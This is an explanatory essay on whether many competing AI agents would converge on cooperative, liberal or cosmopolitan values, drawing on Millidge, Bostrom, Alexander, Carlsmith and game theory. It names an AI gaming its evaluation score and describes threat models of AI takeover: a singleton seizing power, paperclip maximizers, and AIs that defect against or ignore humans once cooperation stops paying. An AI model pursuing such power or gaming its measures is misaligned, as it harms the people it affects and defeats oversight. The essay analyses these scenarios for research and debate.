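# Would a society of AI agents develop cooperative and cosmopolitan values?

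## What the claim says and what it denies

The convergence claim is the hypothesis that a large number of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that had to live with one another, by trading, bargaining and competing, would arrive at norms of cooperation, tolerance and respect much like the liberal values of many human societies. The claim covers even unaligned AIs, whose goals are not the ones their makers or humanity at large would want them to have. For example, a company might build a system to cure diseases but end up with one whose only goal is to raise its score on the test the company uses to measure cures.

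### One AI or many

The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out the claim in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) He divides possible futures into two kinds. Under "AI monotheism", one system keeps using its new abilities to improve itself further, and gets so far ahead that it gains all power. The outcome then depends on the goals it started with. People live well if its makers aligned it, but if they failed and its goal happens to be making paperclips, the stock example, it turns the world and everyone in it into paperclips. Under "AI polytheism", no system gets that far ahead, and many AIs, perhaps trillions, go on competing in some economic or military balance. Millidge thinks researchers understand the monotheistic future fairly well and have hardly explored the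 polytheistic one.

The ruler in the monotheistic picture is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The definition covers a world dictatorship, but also a democratic world republic whose inhabitants pursue different aims. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could even form without conquest, if all advanced cultures came to accept the same values, or if a moral code spread until it was in everyone's interest to adopt it. On that reading, a society of AIs whose values converged completely would itself be a singleton, and the contrast between one and many would disappear.

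To study what shapes an AI's values, it is more useful to define a singleton more narrowly, as a single agent or fully unified group that no rival can check. A world dictator with no foreign enemies and no opposition at home would be one. In a multipolar world, many agents hold power and none is stronger than all the others together. Eighteenth-century Europe was multipolar because even its strongest state had to fear a coalition of the rest. Millidge likewise notes the big gap between being "more powerful than anybody" and being "more powerful than everybody". An AI in that gap can beat any single rival but still has to care what its rivals think of it.

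Even so, the number of AIs may matter less to people than to the AIs. One commenter on Millidge's talk argues that highly capable AIs would coordinate so well that humans would see something like a single agent, much as humans look like one organism to a wild animal that strays into their territory. Humans could then find a multipolar world hard to distinguish from one ruled by a single AI.

The convergence claim implies that the starting goals of unaligned AIs do not settle what the future will contain. It also contradicts a gloomier account of competition, which Millidge takes from Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". On that account, competition forces agents to give up whatever they value apart from winning, and AIs, which can copy themselves very quickly, would end up as identical maximizers of power and resources. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith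 (2025) summarizes the worry: power wins competitions, and power is not the same thing as goodness, so agents who trade some goodness for some power may gain an advantage each time. His extreme case is agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. Nobody can make a deal with them to slow down, because slowing down offers them nothing they want. The convergence claim therefore requires competition that is strong enough to affect strange goals and in which cooperators do better than locusts.

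The answer affects how bad it would be for unaligned AIs to inherit the future. In the monotheistic picture, a failure of alignment loses nearly everything, because one system's accidental goals determine what happens afterward. If the convergence claim is true, a failure in a world of many AIs would still leave a civilization with something like promises, rights and toleration. The loss would then be smaller, provided that this civilization had moral worth of its own. Such a civilization would not necessarily help the people alive at the time, since a society can be orderly among its members and still exclude everyone else. If the claim is true, people should also worry beforehand about how power is distributed among AIs, which would matter a great deal alongside the goals each AI starts with.

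### Possible goals and surviving goals

A common objection is that the convergence claim contradicts the orthogonality thesis, one of the founding ideas of AI safety. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the thesis that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. So a highly intelligent AI could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

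The thesis rests on the idea that a search for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online collection about AI alignment, illustrates this with an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many paperclips, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital also gives a strong form of the thesis, in which creating an agent with an odd goal is no harder than pursuing the goal itself.

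All of this concerns which agents could exist, while the convergence claim concerns which goals last and spread once agents have to deal with one another, so the two are compatible. Similarly, someone could found a company whose only purpose is to give away its stock to passers-by, and excellent managers could run it with great skill, but hardly any such companies survive. Bostrom does not treat his thesis as a forecast either. He notes that it leaves open how easy any given combination of intelligence and goals would be to build, and he discusses several ways of predicting what a superintelligent system would want.

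Some writers treat the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes Bostrom's modest claim about possibility from a much bolder one, that people should expect almost no relationship between how intelligent a system is and what it wants. The post objects that arguments for the modest claim end up lending support to the bolder one. Only the bolder claim counts against convergence, and only if it also applies to AIs that have lived among other AIs for some time.

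The orthogonality thesis does imply, however, that intelligence alone does not make an agent decent, so any convergence would have to come from the pressure of living among other agents. Bostrom also argues that an agent normally has reason to keep its final goals, because a future self with other goals would no longer serve the present ones. A paperclip maximizer will not become tolerant merely because its neighbours are, so social pressure would have to work in some other way. Agents with unsuitable goals might lose resources and leave fewer copies of themselves, or an agent might have reason by its own standards to change its goals. Bostrom suggests that an agent that misses good deals because nobody trusts it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change.

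Even if competition selects among goals, it does not follow that it selects kind ones. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from 2026, accepts that competition selects among goals, but argues that it favours those that lead an agent to become more intelligent, keep its options open and improve its picture of the world. The end point, if there is one, would be "neither human morality nor paperclips". Advocates of the convergence claim therefore have to show why selection would lead towards cooperation and tolerance in particular.

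### Four claims in one

The claim that AIs would develop cooperative values can mean at least four things, and debates about it often go wrong because each side has a different meaning in mind. Separating these meanings requires distinguishing norms from values. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and enforce on one another, such as queueing, which people enforce by complaining when someone pushes in. A value is something an agent cares about for its own sake, as a person may care about a friend. A group can follow a norm even when hardly any of its members hold the corresponding value. For example, drivers may stop at a red light on an empty road only because there is a camera.

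Suppose one AI runs solar farms and sells electricity to another AI that runs a chip factory, and neither has goals any human would have chosen for it.

*AIs will cooperate with one another.* The factory AI pays its bills because the solar AI would otherwise cut off the supply. This is instrumental cooperation, meaning that the AI cooperates because doing so serves its own goals. It is the least controversial of the four claims. A commenter on Millidge's talk points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose name Millidge attaches to the monotheistic story, worked on how superintelligent AIs could make deals with each other. But such cooperation is only as reliable as the circumstances that make it useful. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and behaves well towards humans because that helps it do so. Once it expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than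 by cooperating, it stops cooperating immediately.

*AIs will value cooperation for itself.* The factory AI discovers a fault in the electricity meter that would let it underpay forever without anyone noticing, and it reports the fault. This is internalized cooperation, which means cooperating because one values the other party or the rule itself, even when defecting would benefit one more. Outside observers may be unable to tell it from calculated cooperation for a long time. Millidge considers a civilization of AIs that can work out, case by case, when defecting is best. They might conclude that it never is. They would then always cooperate, but on his account they would not have values in the moral philosophers' sense.

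*Their norms will be liberal.* A third AI owns a stretch of desert and wants to cover it with mosaics, which the other two consider pointless. They leave it alone, respect its title to the land, and take a boundary dispute to an arbitrator instead of sending in machines. Liberal norms include tolerance of different aims, secure rights for individuals, and settling disputes by rules rather than force. Groups can cooperate without being liberal, as armies and cartels do. Millidge's own example of an extreme cooperator is the Borg, the collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs everyone it meets into a joint consciousness. Evidence that AIs work well together is therefore only weak evidence that they would tolerate an AI, or a person, who wanted to be left out.

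*Their concern will reach humans.* Suppose a village downstream from the chip factory has nothing the AIs want to buy and cannot harm them. AIs with cosmopolitan values, meaning concern for others regardless of their kind, origin or usefulness, would leave enough water in the river. AIs that were liberal only among themselves might respect one another's property and still drain the river. The villagers are outsiders, meaning those who are affected by the group's conduct but whose cooperation the group does not need.

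Several commenters on the talk concentrate on this last claim. One commenter can imagine machines with their own forms of trust, reputation and affection, but sees no good reason to be confident that these would include humans. Another grants that competition produced decency among humans of similar power, but finds the human treatment of other species discouraging. A reply defending the talk accepts that cooperation, even if it is a common result of competition, "doesn't have to involve humans". This is a serious difficulty because the pressures behind the convergence claim depend on agents being able to help or harm each other. The villagers can do neither to the AIs, so something else would have to lead the AIs to care about them.

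### Convergence and inheritance

AIs might come to have humanlike norms through either convergence or inheritance. Convergence means developing the same trait independently because similar pressures reward it, as birds and bats separately evolved wings. Inheritance means getting the trait by copying it from a source. Today's language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, so a model that proposes an equal split of a reward may have picked up the idea from people.

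Bostrom lists inheritance as one way to predict an AI's goals. His example was a digital copy of a human brain, which might keep the original's motives, although he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Language models inherit from humans through text. Millidge appeals to both convergence and inheritance. He expects a society of AIs to reinvent something like liberalism, "like convergent evolution", and observes that language models already understand human values very well because people have written those values down.

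These are separate arguments, and evidence for one gives little support to the other. If AIs treat each other fairly because they learned fairness from human text, we still don't know whether competition would preserve or weaken the habit. If fairness arose by convergence, the pressure that produced it would help maintain it for as long as that pressure lasted. Inheritance may still offer outsiders more hope, because human writing contains a good deal of concern for strangers, animals and the weak, and an AI could absorb that concern even though no bargain would have required it.

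It is difficult to tell convergence from copying in existing systems. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a conversation with the AI safety researcher known as Davidad, one of the two participants proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the leading language models grasped what it means to be good, and no longer merely mirror human values. A "natural abstraction" is a concept that very different learners would all arrive at because of how the world is organized. If the proposal is right, the models partly discovered goodness, which would be convergence through learning and not through dealings with other agents. But both of those models had learned from human writing, so one would expect them to behave well whether they had discovered goodness or copied human values very accurately. A clearer test of convergence would need agents that had never learned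 from human text and that developed their norms only by dealing with one another.

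## The argument for convergence, step by step

Millidge's case for convergence draws on biology and human history, and not on experiments with AI agents. His talk moves quickly and never lists its premises, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Many AIs of comparable power persist, and none can overrule all the others.
2. Competition among them rewards groups whose members cooperate.
3. Cooperation lasts only if the group can detect and punish defection, which means taking the benefits of cooperation without doing one's part.
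4. The ways of doing this settle into norms, which members teach to newcomers and which become values.
5. Among agents with different aims, liberal norms allow the largest groups to work together.
6. A society of AIs would therefore tend toward cooperative and liberal values.

The first five steps are premises and the sixth is the conclusion. The conclusion depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a 33% chance.

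### Why one type might not take over

Millidge uses plankton, the tiny organisms that drift in the sea, to show that harsh competition need not end with the fittest type replacing all the others, an outcome that would make premise 1 false. There are a great many kinds of plankton, even though they live in Malthusian conditions (named after the economist Thomas Malthus), meaning that they multiply until there is barely enough to live on. Any small advantage therefore counts. The ocean is also much the same from place to place, so one would expect the fittest kind to have crowded out the rest long ago.

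One reason he gives for this is that extra investment in any one ability brings diminishing returns. Another is that an organism has limited energy, and energy spent on armour cannot go to reproduction, so it cannot be the best at everything. He adds that the arrival of one species creates openings for others, such as those that feed on it.

Together, these pressures produce frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it already is. When one species multiplies, the others gain more from specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks and species with unrelated strategies recover. For example, suppose a new design of trading AI earns 10 units a day while it is rare, and every other design earns 6. As it spreads, rivals learn to exploit its habits, and its daily earnings fall by 1 unit for each tenth of the market it holds. The new design stops spreading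 when it holds four-tenths of the market, because it then earns 6 like the others.

Millidge sees a close parallel in coalition politics, where people band together to stop a would-be ruler whom none of them could stop alone. Carlsmith, who is much more worried about competition, also doubts that competitors fall on a single scale from weak to strong. He points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

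However, the plankton example does not fully support premise 1. An ecosystem can contain many species while one of them holds most of the resources, so variety does not guarantee comparable power. Countermeasures also take time. In the trading example, the rivals survive long enough to study the newcomer, but an AI that copied itself very quickly might eliminate them first. An AI could also foresee a future rival and destroy it early, which plankton cannot do. Millidge himself thinks a singleton may be the eventual outcome. Once one exists, nothing dislodges it, so the chance that the world has one should grow over time.

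### From group advantage to shared values

The second premise rests on the observation that when many individuals are fighting one another, those who form a group can overpower the others one at a time. Cooperation is thus a way of competing, and Millidge says it has evolved independently many times. He sees forms of affection and friendship in pets and other mammals, which do better when they have companions to help them out of trouble. He also describes the origin of animals as a case of cooperation, in which single cells joined together, specialized, and became far more successful than they had been alone.

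Cheats threaten every such group. In cancer, for example, some cells reproduce at the expense of the rest of the body. Millidge argues that anger and envy help sustain cooperation among people, because anger leads them to punish those who break the social contract and envy helps prevent anyone from becoming powerful enough to ignore everyone else. The basic idea is that a group that tolerates cheats will soon break up. Game theory gives more exact conditions for when punishment and reputation work.

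The fourth premise connects policing to values. Millidge thinks people get their values partly from innate drives that evolution gave them, such as avoiding hunger and pain, and partly from the huge amount of information they absorb from the culture around them. Children aren't born knowing their society's rules, so each generation has to teach them to the next, and in doing so it simplifies the rules and finds reasons for them. For example, "Do not steal" summarizes a long calculation about what happens to thieves when other people fight back. Over many generations, this process produces ideals such as justice and duty, and eventually philosophical theories such as utilitarianism.

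This story may explain why humans have some cooperative values without explaining why AIs would have similar ones. One commenter on Millidge's talk argues that evolution could have solved the same problem with social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another thinks an AI would not need a recognizable form of affection, curiosity or anger to spread through the environments it is likely to meet. These objections weaken the case for a close resemblance to human psychology more than they weaken the convergence claim itself, which requires AIs to keep promises and tolerate one another but not to feel envy.

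A harder problem is that premise 4 has cooperation come first and lead to the value. Another commenter notes that people value friendship for its own sake and cooperate as a result. Evolution can explain why the value came first in humans, because affectionate ancestors cooperated more and left more descendants. But an AI that only works out that cooperation benefits it may never acquire the affection.

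Even if agents come to value whatever regularly helps them succeed, that could include power as well as kindness. Carlsmith suspects that agents gain an edge when they start to value useful things for their own sake, and that this creates a steady pressure towards his "locusts", which want only growth. A company that expands in order to cure diseases could likewise end up wanting only to expand. The fourth premise therefore needs a reason why agents would internalize the rules of cooperation sooner than the pursuit of power.

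### Why the norms would be liberal

If ten AIs have ten different final goals, a group that requires its members to share a goal can have only one member, while a group that requires them only to keep the peace and honour their contracts could include all ten. Millidge understands liberalism in roughly this way. He calls it a social technology, in which people with different beliefs agree to set their differences aside for a while and can then produce something that benefits them all. He claims that large liberal societies outcompeted most others during the 18th and 19th centuries, and speculates that the AI version might be a "mind liberalism" with terms broad enough to attract very different minds.

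The historical evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. Carlsmith remarks that people who trust liberal arrangements to keep winning are relying on about a hundred years of data. Humans have tried only a small part of the range of possible political systems, and a much less attractive one might be more competitive.

AIs may also have other ways of forming large groups. Millidge argues that an AI that did not care about paperclips would have no reason to join a collective devoted to them. A commenter replies that the AI and the collective could bargain. If the AI wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, they could merge into one agent that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both might do better than before. This would be large-scale cooperation without toleration, since they would no longer be separate agents with different values.

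AIs could also coordinate by command. Millidge explains the limits of ancient empires by the pharaoh's need for generals, who might try to replace him. An AI ruler could send an exact copy of itself instead. If liberalism succeeded partly because rulers could not fully control the people they depended on, an AI ruler with loyal copies would have less need for liberalism.

### The opposite view: Moloch

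In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reached nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. Moloch is an ancient god to whom, according to tradition, people sacrificed their children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for situations in which competitors sacrifice what they care about for an advantage that none of them keeps.

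One of his examples is an island with plenty of food, where a few newly arrived rats have time to make art. After some generations there are ten thousand rats, as many as the island can feed, and some of each new generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time searching for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it goes extinct. A sect that limits its births to prevent overcrowding also dies out, because its more numerous enemies overwhelm it.

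The general pattern starts when competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing some other value. Those who do so prosper, and the others have to follow or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, the value is gone and their relative positions are about the same as before. This can happen even if all of them hate the result.

Alexander recognizes that human life is mostly better than this. He gives four reasons:

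- Resources are sometimes plentiful enough for people to do things that do not help them win.
- Physical limits make some kinds of ruthlessness useless. For instance, a slave who never sleeps soon stops being productive.
- Some competitions reward pleasing people. A coffee plantation has to satisfy its customers, and has to offer terms that its workers will accept.
- People coordinate, through governments, customs and friendships, to change one another's incentives.

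He expects technology to weaken these protections. Once a robot can pick coffee more cheaply, for example, the plantation's owner has no reason to care what the workers want. His preferred solution, and the only lasting one in his picture, is a single superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to end the competition permanently. The other picture treats such a singleton as the great danger.

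Most of Alexander's examples are about people, but Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a blog post about a paper by El and Zou that borrows his metaphor, says the evolutionary forces apply to AI agents "in exactly the same way". The pattern does carry over, since it requires only competitors and something they can give up, though its strength could be very different. Software can copy itself much faster than rats can breed, which would use up spare resources sooner, but AIs might also be much better than rats at agreeing to stop.

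### Where the two accounts part

Millidge and Alexander agree that intense competition removes whatever does not help competitors survive, but they disagree about whether human values help. Alexander thinks that art, philosophy and love flourish because the present is an unusual time of plenty. Millidge thinks that love and kindness came out of scarcity, because they made our ancestors better at working together. He argues that if Malthusian competition could produce humans, a model in which it destroys all values must be wrong somewhere. He also thinks that slack, the freedom that spare resources give agents to do something other than survive, mostly produces random drift, and that most random changes are for the worse.

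They may each be right about different values. Rats that shared food and drove out thieves could well outlast rats that foraged alone, so competition might preserve sharing. But it would not bring back the art, and a loyal band of rats could still raid its neighbours. Competition plausibly supports values that help members of a group work together, but it is much less clear that it would support art, leisure, or care for those who can never help in return.

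Carlsmith objects that Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. The first is like an arms race, where a reliable agreement to have fewer weapons would leave both countries better off. If AIs are as good at making agreements as Millidge expects, they should escape many such traps. The second is that one side sometimes wins because of what it values. Normally an agent with good values can copy a paperclip maximizer's strategy for gathering resources and differ only in how it finally uses them. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It fails when the winning strategy involves something a good agent refuses to do, such as lying or causing suffering. An agreement cannot fix this if the other side likes things as they are, so the cooperators would have to keep such agents from becoming powerful.

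*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an earlier reply to Alexander by Nintil, argues that niceness can triumph if we assume that everyone is 95 per cent selfish rather than 100 per cent. This seems reasonable for a theory about people, but it helps less with unaligned AIs, because the 5 per cent of unselfishness is part of what the convergence argument is supposed to explain. AIs might have inherited it from human text, but then the argument would depend on inheritance as well as competition.

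### Objections to the talk, and a concession

A commenter on Millidge's talk objects that friendship, play, democracy and the like do not maximize competitive success. They may work better than fighting everyone, but something else could work better still. The commenter compares this with a mistake that Yudkowsky attributed to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI with the goal of compressing sensory data, or finding shorter descriptions of it, would do science and create art. Both activities help with compression more than doing nothing does, but the AI could score far higher by building a machine that sent it an encrypted stream of zeros and then revealed the key. The stream would look like noise until the key made a very short description possible.

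In competition, the objection is that an AI might do better by copying itself onto every chip it acquires than by making friends. This is a serious possibility because mammals never had that option. But copying would not necessarily win, because frequency-dependent selection should also work against a large population of identical copies. A rival that found one weakness could exploit it in all of them.

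Another commenter objects more broadly that there is "no natural force that systematically produces goodness". The commenter associates this view with what Carlsmith calls deep atheism, a basic distrust of nature and intelligence as sources of goodness. The commenter agrees with Millidge that slack is not such a force, but argues that competition is not one either.

In the reply, which he evidently wrote himself, Millidge mostly agrees. He says that competition can produce goodness, and did produce things we would call good during human evolution, but that it does not do so systematically and the result depends on the circumstances. He also accepts that the cooperation need not include humans or lead to values that people consider good.

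This is a large concession. The human case shows that competition can lead to something good, but a single case is little evidence of how often it does. People also judge the outcome by values that came from the same process, so their approval is not surprising. A society of AIs might be equally satisfied with its own history, whatever it had done.

### The most exposed premises

The premises about the advantages of cooperation and the need to punish cheats are the most secure. Alexander himself relies on coordination to explain why human life is not worse. The premise that many comparable AIs will persist is far less certain, but it is a condition of the argument, which does not apply if a singleton takes over.

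Premises 4 and 5 are the most open to doubt, because they could be false even in the world the argument was made for. Premise 4 assumes that a process that worked in humans, who inherit affection and learn their society's rules as children, would work similarly in agents that might do neither. Premise 5 assumes that toleration is the best way to build a large group, but AIs might be able to merge or to command perfectly loyal copies instead. Even if both premises are true, they explain only why AIs would accept one another as members, not why they would consider the needs of outsiders, for example by leaving enough water in the river for the villagers downstream.

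## When self-interested agents cooperate

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose, and they have worked out fairly exactly when agents who care nothing for one another will still cooperate. They usually start with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the solar AI and the factory AI trade electricity for payment once, and each has to send its part before it knows what the other has sent. Cooperating means sending what it promised, and defecting means sending nothing. The table gives the payoffs in units of whatever each AI wants, with the solar AI's payoff first.

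| | Factory AI cooperates | Factory AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Solar AI cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Solar AI defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the factory AI cooperates, the solar AI gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If the factory AI defects, the solar AI gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for it either way. The factory AI can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Greater intelligence would not help them, because their reasoning is already correct.

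Game theorists call the four payoffs temptation (T, here 5), reward (R, 3), punishment (P, 1) and the sucker's payoff (S, 0). Any game in which T > R > P > S has the same structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this includes simple exchange. In its example, Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each would most like to have both caps, so each does better by keeping their own, whatever the other does. Yet both would gain from a swap. Traders therefore need some further reason to keep their side of a bargain. Programs that could read each other's code might have one even in a single exchange, but the classic reason is that the traders expect to meet again.

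### Repeated dealings

Suppose the two AIs trade every month and don't know which month will be the last. The discount factor, d, is how much next month's payoff counts relative to this month's. If d is 0.9, a payoff next month is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. An agent may discount the future because it is impatient or because the relationship might end, and the math is the same either way.

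The harshest response to cheating is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect forever. If both AIs follow this rule and neither cheats, each gets 3 every month, which is worth

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

An AI that cheats gets 5 this month and 1 in every month afterward, which is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 0.5. With d at 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 units and cheating 14. With d at 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the AI cheats.

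For any payoffs, the condition is d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is how much the cheater's monthly payoff falls once retaliation begins. Agents therefore need more patience when cheating is more profitable, and less when the breakdown of cooperation would hurt them more.

This condition allows cooperation to last, but doesn't guarantee that it will start. Two AIs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. Cooperation also breaks down if both sides know which month is the last. They will defect in that month because they have no future cooperation to lose, which removes the reason to cooperate in the month before, and so on back to the beginning.

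In a large society, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, and retaliation then depends on news. Suppose the solar AI sells to a new buyer each month. If it cheats one, there is a probability m that all its later partners learn of it and refuse to cooperate with it again. Otherwise none of them finds out. Cheating brings 2 extra units now. With probability m, it also costs 2 units in every later month, because the AI gets 1 instead of 3. It pays to stay honest if

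2 ≤ 2m(d + d² + …) = 2md/(1 − d), which means d ≥ 1/(1 + m).

If cheating always becomes known, m is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, as before. The threshold rises to 0.67 if cheating becomes known half the time, and to 0.91 if it becomes known one time in ten. (The formula is this simple because the gain from cheating and the later monthly loss are both 2.) Better detection can therefore make up for impatience, which supports the premise that a group must catch cheaters to cooperate.

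### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments to find out which strategies do well in the repeated game. He invited academics, and later also readers of computer hobbyist magazines, to submit programs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random, with the payoffs above. The program with the highest average score won.

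Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It also won the second tournament, which drew 63 entries from people who knew the results of the first but not how long the matches would be. Axelrod concluded that a good strategy is never the first to defect, retaliates when the other side defects, forgives afterward, does not try to outdo its opponent and is simple enough for others to understand.

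Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects first. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports 50,000 repetitions of a large tournament in which tit for tat never won a match. It won Axelrod's tournaments overall because it earned 3 points a round with many partners, while more aggressive programs were often stuck earning 1.

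In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving original programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so tit for tat's original win was partly lucky. It also depended on the other entries, which cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many entrants had designed their programs to get along with tit for tat.

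When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation fell to 65% and tit for tat lost its lead. They also ran an error-free tournament with 272 strategies. Strategies trained by learning algorithms took most of the top places, apparently in part by exploiting weaker opponents. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came 16th. Knight and colleagues think a different list of principles, including "Be a little envious" and "It is acceptable to be clever," fits these winners better.

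Errors are damaging because tit for tat punishes accidents. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another error interrupts them. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, even a small error rate eventually brings their average payoff down to that of two players choosing at random, which here is 2.25 a round instead of 3.

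More forgiving strategies can avoid this. The entry describes simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in which successful strategies multiplied and players sometimes made errors. Most runs in a first series, published in 1992, ended with everyone defecting. But when the starting mix included a strategy close to tit for tat, that strategy survived in small numbers until the defectors ran out of players to exploit, then spread, and was finally replaced by a more generous version. In a second series with a wider range of strategies, 90% of runs reached steady cooperation. Most of those runs ended with a strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one.

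The simulations support the premise that competition can reward cooperation, at least among agents who meet repeatedly and can respond to what others do. They don't support the idea that competition rewards kindness in general. Defectors exploit agents who cooperate unconditionally, and so do several of the most successful strategies.

### Judging strangers

Direct retaliation works only between agents who meet again. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation, including strangers, partly to protect their own. Researchers usually model this with a donation game, in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to provide another with a larger benefit, while others watch and judge. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, connects such models to the human interest in gossip, since gossip lets people avoid cooperating with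 a cheat they have never met.

Whether self-interested agents cooperate depends on how onlookers judge them. Under most of the norms that researchers study, it is good to help someone in good standing and bad to refuse. The norms differ on how to treat someone with a bad reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) used simulations to compare four norms. The simulated population had 100 members, help was worth five times what the helper gave up, and everyone shared the same opinion of each member.

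| Norm | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Approximate rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Shunning does poorly because anyone who meets an agent in bad standing ends up in bad standing too, whatever they do. Stern judging does best here but depends heavily on members agreeing about each other's reputations. When Pires and colleagues let members keep private opinions of each other, cooperation under a norm close to stern judging fell almost to zero. If I think you refused to help a cheat and my neighbour thinks you refused to help an honest agent, we will treat you differently, and others will then disagree about us. A norm close to image scoring produced only moderate cooperation but was less affected by disagreement.

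Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, describe eight norms, known as the "leading eight", that produce full cooperation and resist invasion by other norms when all information is public. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found that the best norm may depend on the size of the community. But *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that standard models assume everyone shares one norm, fixed from outside, although experiments show that people differ in the norms they apply. The models therefore show that some norms would sustain cooperation if everybody already held them. The convergence argument also needs an explanation of how agents with unrelated goals would come to share a norm, which these models do not provide.

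### Who pays for punishment

As well as withholding help from cheaters, groups can actively harm them, but someone has to give something up to do it. Suppose ten AIs share a power line and one of them steals electricity, which will make each of the other nine lose 2 units. Any of the nine could stop the theft by giving up 5 units. This would save the group 18 units, but whoever acted would give up 5 to save only 2 of their own, so each waits for another to act.

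An agent that cooperates but never punishes is better off than one that does both, so punishers should decline relative to cooperators who don't punish. O'Connor calls this the second-order free-rider problem. Yet people do punish cheats, even in experiments where they won't meet them again. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues call this a puzzle in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), because existing models implied that altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups.

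Sharing the burden of punishment helps. If all nine AIs act together, each gives up about 0.6 units and saves 2. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheats collectively. Punishers also give up little once the threat of punishment deters everyone, because they rarely have to carry it out. Punishment is hardest at the beginning, when cheats are common and punishers are few.

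A group can also punish members who fail to do their share of the punishing. Such a system can be very stable, but it will enforce whatever rule the group has. It could uphold a ban on stealing electricity or a ban on trading with AIs from a particular company, because members would lose more than they gained by ignoring either ban. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

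### The folk theorem

The same problem affects repeated games in general. Game theorists knew the result now called the folk theorem in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough, they can sustain almost any division of the gains that gives each of them more than their fallback, meaning what they can secure however the others behave. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the fallback is 1 unit a round, which a player can always get by defecting.

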